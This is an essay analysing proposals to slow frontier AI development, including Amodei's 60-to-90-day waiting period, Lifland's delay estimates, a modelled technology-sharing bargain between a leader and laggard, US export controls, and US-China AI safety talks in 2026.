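In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to set AI "speed limits". Under his outline, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that companies would also have to meet corresponding safety standards before training or deploying more capable systems.

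A law of this kind would bind all American companies, so none would lose ground to an American rival by obeying it. The law would remove much of the advantage of moving first within the United States. A voluntary promise can do the same only if every company keeps it.

The most novel part of the outline is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model. During that time the company couldn't use the model to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reactor from running away.

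The wait has a larger effect when AI does more of the research. Suppose a lab needs five months to build its next model with the help of its old AI, and would need four with the help of its new one. If it has to use the old AI for the first three months, it finishes after 4.6 months instead of four. If the new AI would have cut the work to two and a half months, the lab finishes after four, a delay of a month and a half. As long as the wait is shorter than the project, the delay is

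wait × (1 − old speed / new speed).

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of the combined effect over many models, both for the proposed rule and for the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
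|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might use salami tactics to avoid it, making many small improvements, none of which counts as significant.

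On the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the actual delay is slightly longer. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that it has put off full internal use of one model.

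Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Blocking models would require officials to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, and the science of assessing these risks is too immature to settle disputes about that. He still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

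Other critics want to stop the technology altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would reduce disputes over how much safety is enough, but officials would still have to decide which systems humans couldn't control.

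An American law can't bind Chinese developers. If they kept going at full speed and didn't depend on American progress, the 60-to-90-day rule would use up about two months of a seven-month lead by the time AI could do all AI research. By the time it could do nearly all white-collar work, the rule would have used up at least half of the lead. The United States could probably follow this rule without falling behind, but a much longer wait would require China to slow down as well.

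### Sharing technology with the follower

A leader could also offer its rival technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain based on the one the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps run, in which states renounce nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power.

The model has a leader and a laggard, which both accumulate ordinary AI knowledge one discovery at a time. Any discovery by the leader may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser suffers a loss. Research costs money and may cause accidents that harm both sides.

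Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one of its older ones, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both resume racing. The laggard gets new technology without paying for research, while the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and no longer has to fear accidents in the laggard's laboratories.

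In one of the paper's examples, research costs 1 per period, has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, and exposes each side to 0.25 in expected accident damage. A discovery earns 0.9 per period, which the two sides split once both have it. Winning the race is worth 1 per period, and losing it costs 4.

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
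| 2 | Accepts the deal | Shares | No race |
| 3 or more | Would accept | Prefers not to share | Race |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. A leader that keeps a discovery to itself earns 0.9 per period from it, instead of 0.45 if it shares. But keeping the discovery restarts the race, so the leader loses 0.25 per period to accidents caused by the laggard and risks being overtaken. When the leader is three or more discoveries ahead, that risk is too small to make sharing worthwhile.

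If the penalty for losing the race is only 1 instead of 4, the bargain fails at every gap. The laggard would accept it, but the leader no longer fears defeat enough to share. So higher stakes, which usually make a race fiercer, can also make this bargain possible. A laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything if the returns from ordinary AI are low, but both sides race at every gap if those returns are very high.

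Paying the laggard to stop can fail because the laggard falls further behind each time the leader makes a discovery. Once the laggard is no longer a threat, the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that saw this coming would start racing before it was too late. Sharing technology avoids this commitment problem because the laggard stays close enough to return to the race. Stafford and Trager find that payments can still work in some cases, including a few in which sharing can't.

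The deal can also survive some secrecy. A laggard that can hide its research may still prefer to comply if accidents are likely or severe, or if transformative AI is probably a long way off. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at a time on a fixed schedule. This arrangement may collapse through bad luck, because a leader that hasn't discovered anything for a while may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating.

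Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons are an encouraging but disputed precedent. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that many more countries would soon have nuclear weapons, yet only nine have them today. Alliances gave many states less reason to want their own. During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, and the 1968 treaty promised it. But some studies find that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

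This bargain makes each period of waiting more valuable to the laggard and stops the gap from growing. It doesn't slow the leader, whose research remains dangerous. China would also have to accept that the United States would get transformative AI first. And because Chinese labs already learn a lot by copying American models, the United States would have to offer them more than they can get without a deal.

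### Slowing the rival

American policy instead tries to keep technology from China. Amodei wants this to continue while American companies slow down. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his argument that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to give themselves breathing room. Mowshowitz lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

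Export controls change the trend in relative strength, and they are especially useful to a leader that slows gradually. Suppose again that the leader is seven months ahead and controls slow an independent rival to three quarters of its normal speed. The table shows how many extra months the leader gains for safety work before the rival catches up.

| Leader's speed | Rival at full speed | Rival at three quarters speed |
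|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 9.3 months |
| Half speed | 7 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters speed | 7 months | No limit, because the lead never shrinks |

Controls therefore add only a little to how long a leader can stop completely, but they may let it move more slowly for years. The three-quarters figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows how much the real controls slow China.

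On 16 November the United States again tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies now need licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese firms could rent them in data centres. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

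Controls can also make the rival hurry, as the American oil embargo did with Japan in 1941. China has the less drastic option of building its own chips. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy, while China tried to develop its own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports his view that China is probably many years behind in chips.

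President Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That gives China slightly less reason to hurry, but it also shortens the time in which American companies can slow down without losing.

### Would a domestic slowdown be enough?

Amodei believes that developers can make the risks of AI "very small" if they make the right choices. Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, though Amodei doesn't say so outright and his plan includes talks with China. Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. They don't expect that within a year or two researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing some of the research.

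Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the research will take. In the example with export controls, a leader at half speed gains 14 months, which is roughly what Amodei hoped for in September. If the research needs five extra years, no realistic lead would be long enough, and China would have to slow down too. Nobody has aligned a superintelligent system, so no track record can settle the question. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

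They also disagree about what to do first. Amodei rejects a pause. According to TechRadar, he briefly raised the idea of a global pause as part of an international agreement in his September essay, but called such an agreement unlikely. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, for which he mentions two designs, Plan A and Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would turn to Plan B, resuming development as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down.

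A pause would be a fairly believable signal that a government wanted a deal, because one that meant to win the race would lose more by stopping. But it would also use up the lead that Plan B depends on. Six months of talks would reduce a seven-month lead to one month if China kept advancing independently, or to four months if half of China's progress stopped when American progress did. China could also agree to talks simply to catch up, as a state with a secret weapons programme might. A fixed end date would limit this loss, but China would then know how long it had to stall.

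Amodei's approach risks less of the American lead but gives China less reason to slow down. American companies that slow down only as far as their lead allows are still trying to stay ahead, so Chinese leaders have no obvious reason to hold back.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI safety, but not about speed. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, even if the armed forces use AI.

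This understanding may make a crisis less dangerous, since it should give leaders a chance to stop an AI system from starting a war. It doesn't affect how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The Chinese account was broader. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. But a government can support human control without accepting a limit on its own progress. Global Times had responded to Amodei's September essay by accusing the United States of trying to protect its monopoly on advanced technology and shut China out of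 global AI governance.

China has some grounds for suspicion. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls, so China would be slowing down while the United States deliberately kept it behind. The United States could help secure a deal by offering to relax the controls in return for verified limits, but it would then lose the extra time they provide.

On the American side, Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. If he believes the winner takes everything, he will see even a short delay as a serious risk. A limit on speed would also need much better verification than a promise about military operations, because each government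 would have to know how fast the other's laboratories were advancing. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
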